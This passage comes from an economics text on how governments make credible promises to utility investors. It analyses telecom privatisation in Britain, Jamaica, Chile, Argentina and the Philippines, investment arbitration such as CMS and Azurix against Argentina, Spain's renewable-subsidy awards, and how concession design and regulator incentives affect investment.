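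The Jamaican case has drawn the most criticism. Levy and Spiller's project concluded that the 1988 licences bound the government effectively. Stirton and Lodge (2002), in *Embedding Regulatory Autonomy*, find this surprising, because the company's claim to a monopoly rested mainly on an 1893 law that did not mention international calls or data services. When competitors appeared, the company could not use the courts to keep them out.

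This objection weakens the case for the monopoly more than the case for the guaranteed return, which was a separate promise. But Stirton and Lodge also report that the return came almost entirely from international calls, especially incoming ones. The company may have invested because these calls were so profitable, rather than because it had much faith in the licences.

They also object more broadly that researchers who treat regulation as a contract between a government and a company may see attempted expropriation whenever a government changes the terms. A government that ends a monopoly may only be responding to cheaper technology. Dhaher suggests applying the theory after such a conflict has been settled. That may suit a government designing its next system, but investors need to know during the conflict whether the government will keep its old promise.

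Levy and Spiller (1996), in *A framework for resolving the regulatory problem*, argue that the credibility of regulation varies with a country's political and social institutions. Their five cases reasonably support this general claim, but only weakly support a rule about which kind of regulation each country should adopt.

### Whether reformers can change an endowment

If a country's institutional endowment is fixed, its government can only choose regulation that suits that endowment. Stirton and Lodge argue that reformers can also change the endowment itself. Jamaica's reforms of the 1990s relied more on parliament, public agencies and administrative law than on the contract law that Levy and Spiller had recommended. A possible defence of the theory is that Jamaica's institutions had improved since Levy and Spiller studied them. Stirton and Lodge answer that if institutions can improve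 in about six years, the endowment explains less than the theory implies. Dhaher takes the same events as support for the theory, because Jamaica moved to a more flexible system as its institutions grew stronger.

The disagreement depends partly on which institution is meant. Administrative capacity can improve quickly. Britain's aid agency spent half a million pounds over two years on Jamaica's new utility regulator, and an economist from the British telephone regulator worked there for 18 months. Legal authority came more slowly, because the law gave the regulator power over "approved organisations" but did not identify any. Until 2000 it could only advise the minister on telephones. A country's courts and party system probably take even longer to change.

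Spiller (1996), in *Institutions and Commitment*, accepts that restraining a government is itself a political choice. His earlier work suggests that politicians might make this choice during the short periods of political unity that unstable countries sometimes have. Spiller thinks reformers can use such a period to build commitments that would be impossible at other times. The next government may undo these commitments, so reformers need restraints that are hard to reverse, such as contracts that the courts will enforce.

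A government can also build a reputation before it seeks private investment. Chile introduced its new electricity rules while the state still owned the companies, so investors could see how the system worked before they bought. This gave them useful evidence of the regulator's competence, but weaker evidence that the government would refrain from underpaying private owners, because a government that underpays a company it owns is mostly taking money from itself.

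## Telecom privatisation in five countries

In all five countries that Levy and Spiller compared, more people wanted telephones than the companies could connect. Britain, Chile, Jamaica and Argentina sold their state telephone companies between 1984 and 1990, while the main Philippine company had been private since 1928. If the theory is right, investment should have risen most where something besides goodwill stopped the government from taking the owners' quasi-rents.

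### Britain before the sale

British investors knew how governments treated telephone prices, because the Post Office had run the network for most of the century. In the early 1970s ministers held its charges down to fight inflation, and by 1975 the telephone business was losing money. Charges then rose by an average of 66% and profits recovered to 15.9% of turnover, but investment did not recover. Spiller and Vogelsang report that the business's capital shrank by roughly 5% a year between 1975 and 1980, while many people were waiting for a line.

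The courts offered a private owner little protection against the same treatment. Parliament could reverse court rulings, and judges seldom overturned regulators' decisions, partly because regulators did not have to explain them at length.

Licences had a better record. Parliament had used them to regulate private utilities before nationalisation, and they protected companies from small policy changes but not from large changes in technology. When Parliament reorganised electricity supply in 1926, it altered the companies' rights without their consent but largely preserved their profits.

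### Who could change BT's licence

The government gave British Telecom (BT) a 25-year renewable licence that contained its price cap. The Telecommunications Act 1984 divided the power to amend the licence among several bodies. Only the Director General of Telecommunications, who headed the new regulator, Oftel, could propose a change.

If BT agreed to the change, the trade secretary had 14 days to object. If the secretary objected, the matter went to the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, an independent competition body. If the commission found nothing in the change against the public interest, the secretary had to sign it.

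If BT refused new terms, the director general had to convince the commission that the existing terms were against the public interest and that the new ones would serve it. The minister could block this referral only on grounds of national security. The commission limited what Oftel could do. In 1989 it rejected Oftel's proposal to control premium-rate chat lines, although it agreed that the lines were causing harm.

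If a new government wanted BT to cut its prices by a fifth, the minister could not order the cut. The director general would have to be willing to propose it, and then either BT or the commission would have to consent. Directors general served for up to five years and commissioners for up to four, and ministers could not dismiss a director general over a disagreement. A government that lasted one term might spend most of it working with its predecessor's appointees, but by the end of a second term it could have appointed the director general and all the commissioners itself.

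The price cap also had an expiry date. If nobody had agreed a new cap by then, BT could charge what it liked, so delay hurt the regulator more than the company.

The main weakness was that Parliament could rewrite the 1984 Act, including its procedure for amending licences. Spiller and Vogelsang accept this but argue that a new procedure might not apply to existing licences, which named the Act they were issued under, and that such an obvious change of the rules would damage the government's reputation.

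### Two million shareholders and a rival

In November 1984 the government offered 50.2% of BT at 130p a share, with only 50p due at once. Investors applied for five times as many shares as it was selling. Small applicants got everything they asked for, while anyone who wanted more than 100,000 shares got none. More than two million people became BT shareholders, and over a million of them bought fewer than 400 shares. The year before, only about 1.6 million British adults had owned shares in any company.

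By the end of the first day, the part-paid shares were trading at 95p, 45p more than the government had sold them for. Spiller and Vogelsang suggest that the discount created some commitment, because a later government that squeezed BT's profits would be taking money from many voters.

This protection may have been weak. A household with 400 shares had invested £520. If a harsh cut in phone prices wiped a fifth off the shares' value, the household would lose £104, but saving £30 a year on its phone bill would make up for that in under four years. Many buyers also sold quickly, and the proportion of shares held by individuals fell from 39% to 29% by June 1985.

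Competition gave BT a more unusual form of protection against a regulator setting its prices too low. The government licensed one rival network, Mercury, and in 1983 promised not to license another national one for seven years. Mercury charged less than BT, so forcing BT's prices down too far would also have hurt Mercury, which could be expected to protest. By 1992 Mercury had about 6% of the market and a trading profit of £155m.

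### A tighter price cap

BT's price cap became much stricter. X rose from 3 to 4.5, then to 6.25 in 1991 and 7.5 in 1993. With inflation at 4%, BT could have raised its capped prices by 1% when X was 3 but would have had to cut them by 3.5% when X was 7.5.

The amendment procedure did not prevent this, and it also gave the regulator a way to threaten BT. In June 1992 the director general, Bryan Carsberg, told BT's managers about the new cap the night before announcing it. If they refused it, he would ask the commission for a wide review. BT feared that such a review could lead to its break-up, and accepted the cap.

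BT remained very profitable throughout, so the tightening of its price cap was not hold-up. The first cap had been generous, and BT was reducing its costs fast, cutting 68,000 jobs between 1990 and early 1993. Spiller and Vogelsang argue that investors in 1984 could have predicted most of the tightening from the high starting prices and the preferences of the bodies involved.

The evidence that the licence caused BT's investment is weaker. BT's fixed assets started growing again in 1981, three years before the sale, after ministers let it charge more to pay for investment. The Conservatives also stayed in office from 1979 to 1997, so no hostile minister tested the licence in the years that Spiller and Vogelsang studied, as they acknowledge. Investors may have trusted the party in power more than the procedure.

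### The windfall tax of 1997

Labour won the election of May 1997 and left the utilities' licences in place. It taxed the companies instead, as its manifesto had promised. Each privatised utility paid a single charge:

tax = 23% × (9 × average yearly profit after the sale − value at the sale)

The windfall tax was based on a company's average annual profit, normally over its first four years after privatisation. If the government had sold a company for £1,000m and it then earned an average of £200m a year, the tax valued it at nine times that profit, or £1,800m, and took 23% of the £800m difference, or £184m. The tax raised about £5.2 billion. BT paid about £510m, roughly a sixth of one year's pre-tax profit.

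Labour justified its windfall tax by arguing that the Conservatives had sold the companies too cheaply, and the first day's trading in BT shares supports that claim. But many of the original buyers who gained had since sold their shares, and the tax fell on owners who might have paid the full market price. Because the tax depended on past profits, no company could reduce it by investing less. The tax could discourage investment only if investors expected another one.

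BT's licence restrained the regulator but not the Treasury. In 1994 Spiller and Vogelsang correctly predicted that a Labour government would stay within the licences for the near future, but that government could still take money from shareholders by taxing past profits. Even so, it announced the tax in advance, applied one formula to all the companies and took a modest amount from BT. This was much milder than the demand of Labour's 1984 conference for renationalisation with no "speculative gain" for shareholders.

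### Jamaica's first licences

From 1945, a British-owned company ran Jamaica's domestic telephone network under a court-enforceable licence that set a minimum return. The network grew modestly.

That licence was to expire in 1966. After independence in 1962, the government told the company that it wanted more Jamaican shareholders and an American-style commission, with no assured return and no further price increases. The parent company stopped investing and sold its stake in 1967.

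The new commission had wide discretion. In the late 1960s it refused the company a price rise that the government supported, so the government taxed telephone services and gave the company an equal subsidy. The commission called this illegal. The episode shows that a regulator's independence does not protect investors if nothing limits what the regulator can decide. By 1975 the domestic company was earning nothing on its shareholders' equity, and Prime Minister Michael Manley's government took it over.

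### The guaranteed return

In 1987 the Jamaican government and the British company Cable & Wireless combined the country's domestic and international telecom businesses in a new company, Telecommunications of Jamaica. Its 1988 licences ran for 25 years, renewable for another 25. They guaranteed an after-tax profit of between 17.5% and 20% of shareholders' equity, which the company revalued every year. Spiller gives the same profit rate and licence length, as do Stirton and Lodge.

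With equity of J$1,000m, the company was entitled to between J$175m and J$200m a year in profit. If it expected only J$150m, it could ask for higher prices. If the minister refused, an arbitrator had to set prices that brought profit back into the range. The government could not disallow any investment, and if it cancelled a licence it might have to buy the assets at market value. The company could sue in Jamaica's courts, with a final appeal to the Privy Council in London.

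Revenue from international calls paid for most of this. Domestic charges were frozen, and by 1991 inflation had reduced their real value to less than a third of the 1980 level. Cheap local calls helped make the sale of the government's shares acceptable. Public support for the sale rose from 36% in March 1990 to 54% in July 1991.

Growth rates worked out from Spiller's figures show how the network developed under different owners:

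| Financial years | Who controlled the domestic company | Lines, growth per year | Fixed assets after inflation, growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–75 | Private owner under the commission | 11.1% | 3.3% |
| 1975–88 | Mainly the state | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| 1988–91 | Telecommunications of Jamaica | 9.1% | 20.5% |

The fixed assets, which cover both the domestic and the international business, grew strikingly after 1988, and the number of lines rose from 81,710 to 106,181. But lines had grown even faster in 1973–75, when the company was earning almost nothing. It may have been finishing projects it had already begun. The number of lines is therefore a poor guide to investors' confidence in any short period.

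It is also uncertain how much of the boom depended on privatisation. The government announced a five-year, $600m expansion plan in April 1988, before it offered shares to the public, and a Japanese public fund lent $62m towards it. Spiller accepts that the company might have expanded without privatisation by using cheap loans of this kind.

The change in Cable & Wireless's behaviour is better evidence that the licence encouraged investment. It had owned nearly half of Jamaica's international telephone company since 1971, yet that company invested slowly and accumulated cash. After 1988, with a guaranteed return, the merged group put most of its operating profit into the network. The domestic company alone invested about $230m in three years, and borrowed almost half of it. The merger itself may explain part of the change, because it let Cable & Wireless fix the domestic network, whose congestion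 had made international investment less worthwhile.

Spiller also tries to infer investors' confidence in the promise from the share price, which was about 20 US cents for most of the period. If the company earned 17.5% for the whole licence and investors required a return of 19% or 20% after inflation, the shares would have been worth 19 to 21 cents, so the actual price would imply that investors believed the promise. But if they required only 15%, the shares should have been worth 37 cents, and a price of 20 cents would suggest serious doubts. The inference therefore depends on a guess about the return investors required.

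### How Jamaica's monopoly ended early

Spiller had warned that the licence might prove politically unstable, partly because of who owned the company. The government had told investors in 1988 that it would keep 40% of the shares, but Manley, who returned to power in 1989, sold them all. By November 1990 Cable & Wireless held 79% of the company, and few Jamaican voters had a stake to defend.

Manley promised in a letter to strengthen the monopoly's weak legal basis so that the last shares would sell for a good price. A bill to do so reached parliament in 1993, but the government shelved it because of strong opposition. Philip Paulwell, who became minister after the 1997 election, favoured competition. In 1998 he licensed five satellite operators, some of which carried international calls that bypassed the Cable & Wireless network. The company sued, and the attorney general argued that the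 1988 licences had been unconstitutional.

The company was also losing its main source of profit. The American telecommunications regulator ordered American companies to cut what they paid to deliver a call to Jamaica from 57.5 to 19 cents a minute by January 2001. The guaranteed return was little help, because the company could have restored its profit only by raising local bills steeply.

In 1999 Cable & Wireless agreed to give up a monopoly that the licences would have preserved until 2013. The market would open to competition in three phases over three years. The company promised 217,000 new lines, about twice as many as the network had in 1991. In return, a new law in 2000 confirmed some of its rights and stopped satellite operators from bypassing its network without a licence. Two new mobile companies paid a total of $92.5m for radio spectrum.

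Stirton and Lodge think the government's actions were arguably a concerted effort to force the company to renegotiate. If so, this was partly a hold-up, since the company had sunk its money in the network and the state used its legal powers to obtain new terms. But Cable & Wireless also had its own reasons to settle, because its London headquarters was losing interest in ordinary telephone calls and wanted to concentrate on business customers and data. The licence did not prevent the renegotiation, but it seems to have given the company a strong position in it.

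### Whether Jamaica is a model

The World Bank presented Jamaica's 1988 licences as an example for countries with weak civil services and unpredictable politics. Stirton and Lodge doubted that the licences had ever secured the monopoly. They drew a different lesson from Jamaica, that a regulator also gains strength from its connections with rival companies, consumers and other public bodies.

Jamaica's regulator had far fewer experts than Cable & Wireless, but on the rules for connecting calls between networks, it could compare the company's claims with technical advice from Digicel, one of the new mobile operators. It had no such check while Cable & Wireless was the only telephone company. Digicel had its own interests, so the regulator needed enough skill to judge both sides.

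This is a useful criticism of a theory that concentrates on one government and one company. It does not show that Jamaica could have started with competition in 1988, when the domestic network was congested and local charges depended on profits from international calls. Spiller, who defended the licences as a whole, called the breadth of the monopoly a political mistake, because the government could have opened equipment sales and new services to competition with little political damage. Stirton and Lodge were writing soon after the reforms, and describe their conclusion as tentative.

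### Chile's detailed laws

Chile relied more on legislation than on licences. Its constitution divided power among a president, two chambers of congress and the courts, so a later government would find it hard to change a law on its own. A 1987 law based telephone prices on the costs of a hypothetical efficient company, and the state sold its main telephone company, CTC, over the next year. Chile had fewer than 7 telephone lines per 100 people in 1990 and about 13 in 1995.

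The electricity rules, which Spiller describes in detail, show how a law can limit a regulator. The regulated wholesale price had to stay within 10% of the price that large customers negotiated. If those customers paid $40 per megawatt-hour, the regulator had to set a price between $36 and $44. It could not cut the price to the cost of fuel unless large customers were already paying about that little. Companies could also take disputes to arbitration.

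Unlike Britain's rules, Chile's soon faced a change of government. In March 1990 an elected government replaced the military regime that had written them. The new government changed the heads of the energy and telecommunications agencies but kept the regulatory system. This fits the theory well, although the economy was also growing fast and the government had its own reasons to reassure investors.

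The electricity figures are less impressive. The capacity of the public supply companies grew by about 51% in the 1980s, almost the same as in the 1970s, when the state owned most of the industry. Private generators were investing about $2 billion in new plants by 1992, but it was too early to see the results.

### Argentina and the Philippines

Argentina offered investors very few safeguards. Its state telephone company, Entel, completed only 49% of local calls in 1990, and a new customer waited two years for a line. President Carlos Menem, who faced a financial crisis, sold Entel in a hurry as two regional companies. The government created the regulator by decree on 22 June 1990 and chose the buyers four days later. The regulator belonged to a ministry, and companies could appeal against its decisions only to the executive.

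Argentina's price rules changed repeatedly. The terms of April 1990 promised a 16% return on assets for two years. By October the government had replaced this with monthly increases linked to inflation and the exchange rate. The new owners took over in November, and the following April an anti-inflation law banned the increases. Spiller thinks Menem's party missed an opportunity to pass a law limiting the regulator's discretion. The party had unusual control of congress, and later, more divided congresses would have struggled to repeal such a law.

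Only three groups of investors made bids. The winners paid about $1.2 billion for 60% of the two companies, counting the government debt they handed over at its market price. The theory predicts this lack of interest, but it less easily explains why Argentina went from about 10 telephone lines per 100 people in 1990 to about 16 in 1995, despite the broken promise on prices. The government broke a larger promise when it froze tariffs in 2002.

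The Philippines had copied American institutions, with an elected president, a congress and a commission that reviewed prices, but the fortunes of the telephone company, PLDT, depended heavily on its owners' relations with the president. The country's Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that President Ferdinand Marcos had secretly held part of the company that controlled PLDT. In 1990, after more than 60 years of private ownership, the country still had only about one telephone line for every 100 people.

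This is good evidence that private ownership and American-style procedures are not enough. Investment later increased because of a 1993 policy that had little to do with courts or the constitution. The government required companies that wanted to offer mobile or international services to also build hundreds of thousands of ordinary lines. The profitable new services helped pay for the lines, and PLDT faced serious competition for the first time.

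### Waiting lists and quick returns

Long waiting lists could also explain much of the investment in these countries. A company with thousands of people waiting for a telephone can be confident that new lines will earn money at once. Digital exchanges were also making networks cheaper and better, so companies might have invested more in the 1980s and 1990s under almost any rules.

High prices and existing demand also shorten the time for which investors have to trust the government. If a line costs £1,000 to install and brings in £350 a year above its running costs, it pays for itself in under three years, ignoring interest. If it brings in only £130 a year, that takes nearly eight years.

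In roughly their first year, Argentina's new telephone companies reported combined operating profits of about $700m after tax but before interest. The investors' 60% share of those profits equalled about a third of what they had paid, so they could invest without much faith in the government's long-term promises.

An investment boom just after a sale is therefore weak evidence of commitment. A better test is whether the company replaces equipment that will take ten or fifteen years to pay for itself, once the waiting list has gone and prices have fallen to normal levels. Levy and Spiller published their comparison in 1994, less than four years after Argentina's companies changed hands and six years after Jamaica issued its licences, which was too early to apply that test to either country.

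## Licences, concession contracts and investment arbitration

Argentina's new telephone companies could recover their money within a few years, but the owner of a gas pipeline or a water network may need decades and so depends more on how the government has worded its promise. Investors usually want the promise in a contract that the government cannot change alone. This may be a licence, like those of BT and the Jamaican telephone company, or a concession, which the World Bank (2024) defines broadly as a legal arrangement giving a firm the right to provide a service. Under a typical concession, the company runs and extends a network for 15 to 30 years and then returns it to the state.

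### What the contract contains

The price formula in a licence limits what the regulator can decide. Under Argentina's gas pipeline licences of 1992, as investors understood them, prices were in dollars, customers paid the equivalent in pesos, and every six months the price rose in line with American producer prices. A formula like this prevents the government from letting inflation erode the price. It also makes customers bear the exchange-rate risk, even in a recession.

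The amendment procedure determines who has to agree to new terms. In Britain, either the company or an independent commission had to agree, while in Argentina the company had to consent in writing. The drawback of requiring the company's consent is that the company can also block a sensible change or demand payment for agreeing to it.

Compensation on termination reduces a government's incentive to cancel the contract. If a government takes over the £1,000m power plant after five years, the owner still has £872m to recover. A government that must pay that amount gains nothing from the takeover. But an owner guaranteed £872m has less reason to fear losing the contract through bad service, so contracts commonly provide less compensation when the owner is at fault. The two sides may then argue over who caused the failure. The clause also doesn't protect the owner if the government cuts prices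 without terminating the contract.

A stabilisation clause protects the company from later changes in the law. Some clauses freeze the law as it applies to the company, while others let the new law apply but require the government to make up the cost. If a new pollution rule would cost the company's plant £10m a year, a freezing clause lets the plant go on polluting, which can leave the public without protection. Under a compensating clause, the plant cleans up and customers or taxpayers pay the £10m, which makes new rules more expensive to adopt.

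Finally, investors want a tribunal that the government does not control. Many use ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, which hears claims under contracts and under investment treaties between countries. A treaty can help an investor whose contract does not provide for such a tribunal. Azurix's water concession sent disputes to the courts of the provincial capital, La Plata, but the ICSID (2006) tribunal heard its case because Azurix was suing under a treaty between the United States and Argentina. To win, Azurix had to show that the province had misused its public powers, not merely breached the contract. Governments lose flexibility under this arrangement because foreign arbitrators can penalise them for policies that their own courts and voters accept.

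### Argentina turns dollars into pesos

CMS, an American company, invested almost $175m to acquire 29.4% of TGN, which ran part of Argentina's gas pipeline network under a 35-year licence. The ICSID tribunal's award, *CMS Gas Transmission Company and the Argentine Republic* (2005), describes how the promise failed in two stages.

By late 1999 Argentina was in recession, but the formula still tied gas prices to American inflation. The companies agreed in January 2000 to wait six months for their increase, and in July to wait two more years and recover the lost income gradually. In its decree approving the second deal, the government called the indexation "a legitimately acquired right". In August a federal judge suspended the deal at the request of the national ombudsman. The companies, the government and the regulator all appealed unsuccessfully, and TGN received no more increases. The court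 had blocked a compromise that both the government and the companies supported, although investors normally look to independent courts for protection.

The second stage came after a run on the banks, a default on the government's debt and several changes of president within days. On 6 January 2002 an emergency law ended the peso's fixed rate of one to the dollar, converted utility prices from dollars to pesos at that rate, and ended their indexation. The prices then stayed frozen.

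A customer whose gas transport had cost $100 now paid 100 pesos. At 3.6 pesos to the dollar, the rate CMS used in its claim, this was worth about $28. Honouring the licence would have meant charging 360 pesos. The government told the tribunal that increases on this scale would have paralysed public services and provoked an uncontrollable public reaction. It also argued that TGN had chosen to borrow in dollars and had warned about devaluation in its 1995 prospectus, and that its export prices had stayed in dollars.

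A company that borrows in dollars does take a risk it could have avoided, but the purpose of a dollar price was to protect investors from devaluation. According to *CMS v. Argentina* (2011), a case summary from the Canadian research institute IISD, the tribunal accepted that the guarantees had been crucial to the decision to invest. It rejected the expropriation claim but found that Argentina had treated CMS unfairly. In May 2005, nearly four years after CMS filed its case, the tribunal awarded CMS $133.2m of the $261.1m it had claimed.

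### Two tribunals on the same emergency

Argentina's main defence was necessity. International law can excuse a state for breaking an obligation if doing so was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, and the state did not contribute substantially to the danger. The treaty with the United States has a separate exception for measures necessary to maintain public order or protect essential security interests.

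The CMS tribunal rejected both defences. It was not convinced that Argentina had no alternative, and it thought the government's earlier policies had helped cause the crisis. It also held that the crisis, though severe, had not led to total economic and social collapse.

LG&E, a Kentucky energy company with shares in three Argentine gas distributors, sued over the same emergency law and under the same treaty. In October 2006 its tribunal also found that Argentina had broken the treaty, but it accepted the defence of necessity for the period from 1 December 2001 to 26 April 2003, so LG&E had to bear its own losses for those 17 months. In July 2007, about five and a half years after LG&E filed its claim, the tribunal awarded it $57.4m. One arbitrator, Francisco Rezek, sat on both tribunals.

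The two awards show that an investor cannot predict whether a promise will protect it in a crisis, even when the treaty and the facts are almost the same. The difference between the amounts awarded does not measure how much the defence was worth, because the companies owned different shares and LG&E's tribunal counted only dividends already lost.

The review of the CMS award did not settle the question of necessity either. In September 2007 a review committee found that the tribunal had made two manifest errors of law. It had treated the treaty's exception as identical to the general rule on necessity, and had never examined whether Argentina met the treaty's own conditions. But the committee was not a court of appeal and could not correct these errors. It annulled the finding that Argentina had breached the treaty by breaking its licence promises, because the tribunal had not explained how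 CMS could enforce promises made to TGN. The $133.2m award still stood, because Argentina had also breached the separate duty of fair treatment.

The emergency law outlasted the emergency. Congress originally declared the emergency until December 2003, but kept extending it until the end of 2017.

### Azurix and the price of a water concession

The Azurix case was not about the economic crisis. Azurix, a subsidiary of the American energy company Enron, won a 30-year water concession from the Province of Buenos Aires in 1999. It paid an entry fee of 438.6m pesos, then worth $438.6m. Argentina later calculated that the other bidders would have paid at most $38.5m. *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (Guasch, 2004) puts Azurix's bid lower, at $277m, still many times the rival offers.

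The dispute began within weeks. Azurix complained that the regulator, for political reasons, prevented it from charging the agreed prices, that the province did not finish waterworks it had promised, and that officials told customers not to pay their bills. Argentina replied that Azurix had overpaid because it was about to sell shares to the public, and that it had not made the investments it owed. In October 2001 the company gave notice that it was leaving. The province rejected the notice, and in March 2002 it ended the concession on the grounds that the company had abandoned it.

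The tribunal decided in July 2006, almost five years after Azurix filed its claim. It found that Argentina had treated the company unfairly and arbitrarily but had not expropriated it. The tribunal awarded Azurix $165.2m of the $685m it had claimed, according to *Azurix v. Argentina (I)*, the case record published by UNCTAD, the United Nations trade agency. A review committee later upheld the award.

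Most of the award, $105.2m, was for money Azurix had put into the business after the purchase. It got only $60m for the entry fee, about 14% of what it had paid. The tribunal reasoned that no well-informed investor would have paid the original price in March 2002, whatever the province had done, and that the contract did not let the company recover the fee by raising prices. The tribunal thus held the province liable for its conduct but did not compensate Azurix for bidding recklessly.

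Argentina left the CMS and Azurix awards unpaid for years. In March 2012 the United States responded by suspending trade preferences for Argentine goods. In October 2013 Argentina settled these two awards and three others with government bonds, at a discount of about 25%. The companies had filed their claims twelve years earlier, and CMS had long since sold its award to another investor.

### Spain's renewable payments

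In 2007 Spain promised by decree to pay solar and wind plants fixed amounts well above the market price, for 25 years in the case of solar. Investors built far more than the government had planned for. Customers' bills did not cover the cost, and by 2013 the electricity system had run up a debt of more than €25 billion. The government started cutting the payments in 2010, and in 2013 it replaced them with a "reasonable return" of about 7.4% before tax over a plant's whole life. Earlier income counted towards this return, so some old wind farms received no further support.

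This closely resembled the hold-up in the simple game, since the plants were already built. Spain argued that investors had been entitled only to a reasonable return, and that 7.4% did not amount to confiscation. Its Supreme Court upheld the new system. That left Spanish investors with little recourse, but foreign ones could sue under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects investment in energy. Tribunals dismissed some of their claims and upheld many others.

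The American company NextEra filed its claim against Spain in 2014 and won about €291m in 2019. Economía Digital's *España pierde en Singapur la batalla por los 291 millones* (2026) reports that it was still trying to collect in October 2026, when it defeated Spain in a Singapore court. By the companies' count, Spain then had 27 unpaid awards worth about €1,750m. A month earlier, El Español's *EEUU embarga a España* (2026) had put the debt at €2,300m, probably including interest and costs.

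Spain, unlike Argentina, can argue that paying the awards would break European law. The European Commission regards compensation for the lost subsidies as state aid, and in 2025 it forbade Spain to pay one of the awards. This argument carries little weight outside Europe. The U.S. Supreme Court has refused to hear Spain's appeal, although Law360's *Spain To Seek 2nd Chance In Award Enforcement Cases* reports that the country will go on resisting. In early October 2026 creditors could enforce about €935m of debt, according to Economía Digital's *España suma cuatro nuevas condenas en EEUU* (2026).

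To collect on a court judgment, a creditor still has to find Spanish property it can legally seize. Blasket, a fund that pursues awards won by other investors, has been trying to do this in several countries. In late October a Belgian court ruled against it, and Spain recovered €75.7m, as Economía Digital's *España logra una victoria judicial en Bélgica por los laudos renovables* (2026) reports.

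### When the company breaks the deal

Governments also suffer from broken contracts. Guasch examined about 1,000 concessions that Latin American and Caribbean countries granted between the mid-1980s and 2000. The parties had renegotiated 41.5% of the concessions outside telecommunications, and 74% of those in water. These figures exclude scheduled price reviews and any changes that the contract provided for. The first renegotiation came after an average of 2.2 years. That average is probably too low, because the data end in 2000 and exclude later renegotiations, but it is still short for contracts meant to last 15 to 30 years.

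Companies requested 61% of the renegotiations, governments requested 26%, and the two jointly requested the rest. The new terms usually favoured the companies. Prices rose in 62% of cases and fell in 19%, and 69% of the new deals postponed investments the company had promised.

Part of the explanation is that a company can make an unrealistically good offer to win the auction and improve its terms afterwards, when it has no competitors and the government is reluctant to interrupt the water supply. In Lima, the winning bidder for the airport promised to pay the state 47% of gross revenue and invest more than $1 billion. It soon asked for changes, and in 2003 it got them. An auction like this may select the company that is best at renegotiating instead of the one that can run an airport most cheaply. Guasch describes the Province of Buenos Aires as one of the few governments to refuse such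 a request, which makes its treatment of Azurix somewhat easier to defend.

How often the parties renegotiated varied greatly with the design of the concession:

| Design | Renegotiated | Alternative | Renegotiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest price to customers wins | 60% | Highest payment to the state wins | 11% |
| Contract specifies investments | 70% | Contract specifies results | 18% |
| No regulator exists | 61% | A regulator exists | 17% |
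| Rules are in the contract | 40% | Rules are in a law | 17% |

The last row is evidence against the view that contracts are the firmest kind of promise, but the comparison does not prove that they are weaker. Water concessions, which are the most prone to renegotiation, may also have been more likely to rely on a contract alone. The figures also predate Argentina's emergency law, which overrode both laws and contracts.

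Guasch also finds that companies usually base their demands on a clause promising to preserve the "financial equilibrium" of the concession, which is similar to a stabilisation clause. A vaguely worded clause that protects a company from new taxes can also let it charge customers for its own bad forecasts. Guasch recommends listing the events that justify an adjustment.

Another solution is to build the adjustment into the contract. Engel, Fischer and Galetovic proposed awarding a road to the bidder that asks for the smallest total toll revenue, in present value, and ending the concession when it has collected that amount. If the winner asks for £500m and tolls bring in £60m a year, the concession lasts about 14 years at a discount rate of 8%. If tolls bring in only £50m a year, it lasts about 21 years, without renegotiation. At £40m a year, the company would never collect £500m in present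 value. The method also suits roads better than services where the company has to attract customers through quality, and lenders may dislike not knowing when the concession will end.

### What a promise costs to break

None of the contracts or treaties in these cases prevented the government from acting. The arbitrators ruled years later and could award only money. This resembles the *Winstar* decision, in which Congress remained free to change the law but the government had to pay for doing so.

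A government can break a promise to an investor and pay very little for it. Suppose it takes £100m from the investor in an emergency, and a tribunal awards half of that plus interest at 2.44% a year, the rate Azurix received for the period before its award. After 12 years, the government settles for three-quarters of what it owes, or about £50m. Discounted at 8% a year, that payment is worth only £20m on the day of the taking. If the tribunal had awarded 8% interest and the government had paid in full, the payment would have been worth £50m on that day.

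Even £50m in damages may not deter a government that faces riots this month. A contract is more likely to influence what the government does after the unrest subsides, when restoring the old terms might cost less than letting the damages grow. This effect is weaker if interest on the damages is low and payment is uncertain, and weaker still if ministers expect to leave office before the damages are due.

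## Independent regulators and investment in telecom networks

Damages that fall due after a minister has left office do little to deter that minister. Many governments have therefore tried delegating price decisions to a regulator who will still be in the job after the next election. Delegation protects investors only if ministers do not interfere with the regulator and the regulator does not want to take the quasi-rents either.

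### What keeps ministers out

A fixed term stops a minister from dismissing a regulator in the middle of a dispute. A budget funded by a levy on companies makes it harder for the government to leave the agency short of staff. If the regulator has to publish its reasons, an appeal body can check whether they are sound. Levy and Spiller class these arrangements as regulatory governance.

A large budget does not guarantee a regulator's independence. Spain's energy regulator was well funded in the early 2000s but basically not independent of the government, according to Evans, Levine and Trillas (2006) in *Lobbies, Delegation and the Under-investment Problem in Regulation*. Critics complained that it had stopped reporting on market power in the electricity market. Investment does not always require an independent regulator, however. Chile attracted investors even though cabinet ministers were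 the regulators, because the law left them little discretion.

Independence also does not determine what the regulator wants, as investors in Jamaica's telephone company found in the 1960s. A regulator with a secure job who shares the voters' priorities will cut prices to running costs as readily as a minister would.

### Choosing a regulator who is friendlier to industry

The remedy in Blackman and Zeckhauser's example, a regulator who favours the industry, has a parallel in central banking. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff suggested that governments hand monetary policy to someone who dislikes inflation more than they do. Evans and colleagues apply the idea to utilities. Their regulator sets the price that maximises

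customers' benefit + α × company's profit

where α is the weight the regulator gives to £1 of profit. A regulator with an α of 1 values £1 of profit exactly as much as £1 of benefit to customers. If a 1% price rise always reduces sales by about η%, the regulator's preferred price is

P = αηc ÷ (α(η − 1) + 1)

where c is the cost of supplying one more unit. The regulator charges more than this only if the company could not otherwise cover its yearly costs. What the company has invested does not appear in the formula, so a company that reduces its fixed costs can keep the savings.

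Suppose each unit costs £10 to supply, η is 2, and customers buy 40,000 ÷ P² million units. The company has fixed costs of £850m. By spending £150m beforehand, it could reduce them to £550m. Leaving out discounting, the results for four regulators are:

| Weight on £1 of profit (α) | Does the company invest? | Price | Benefit to customers | Gain to company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | £14.42 | £2,775m | £0 |
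| 1.5 | No | £14.42 | £2,775m | £0 |
| 2 | Yes | £13.33 | £3,000m | £50m |
| 3 | Yes | £15.00 | £2,667m | £189m |

If the company invested under the first regulator, the price would drop to £11.97, which just covers the lower fixed costs and repays none of the £150m. The second regulator would let it keep only about £6m. The company invests once α reaches about 1.83, and customers are better off as long as α stays below about 2.58. With an α of 3, the investment still benefits customers and the company combined, but the company takes more than the whole gain, so customers pay more than they would have without the investment.

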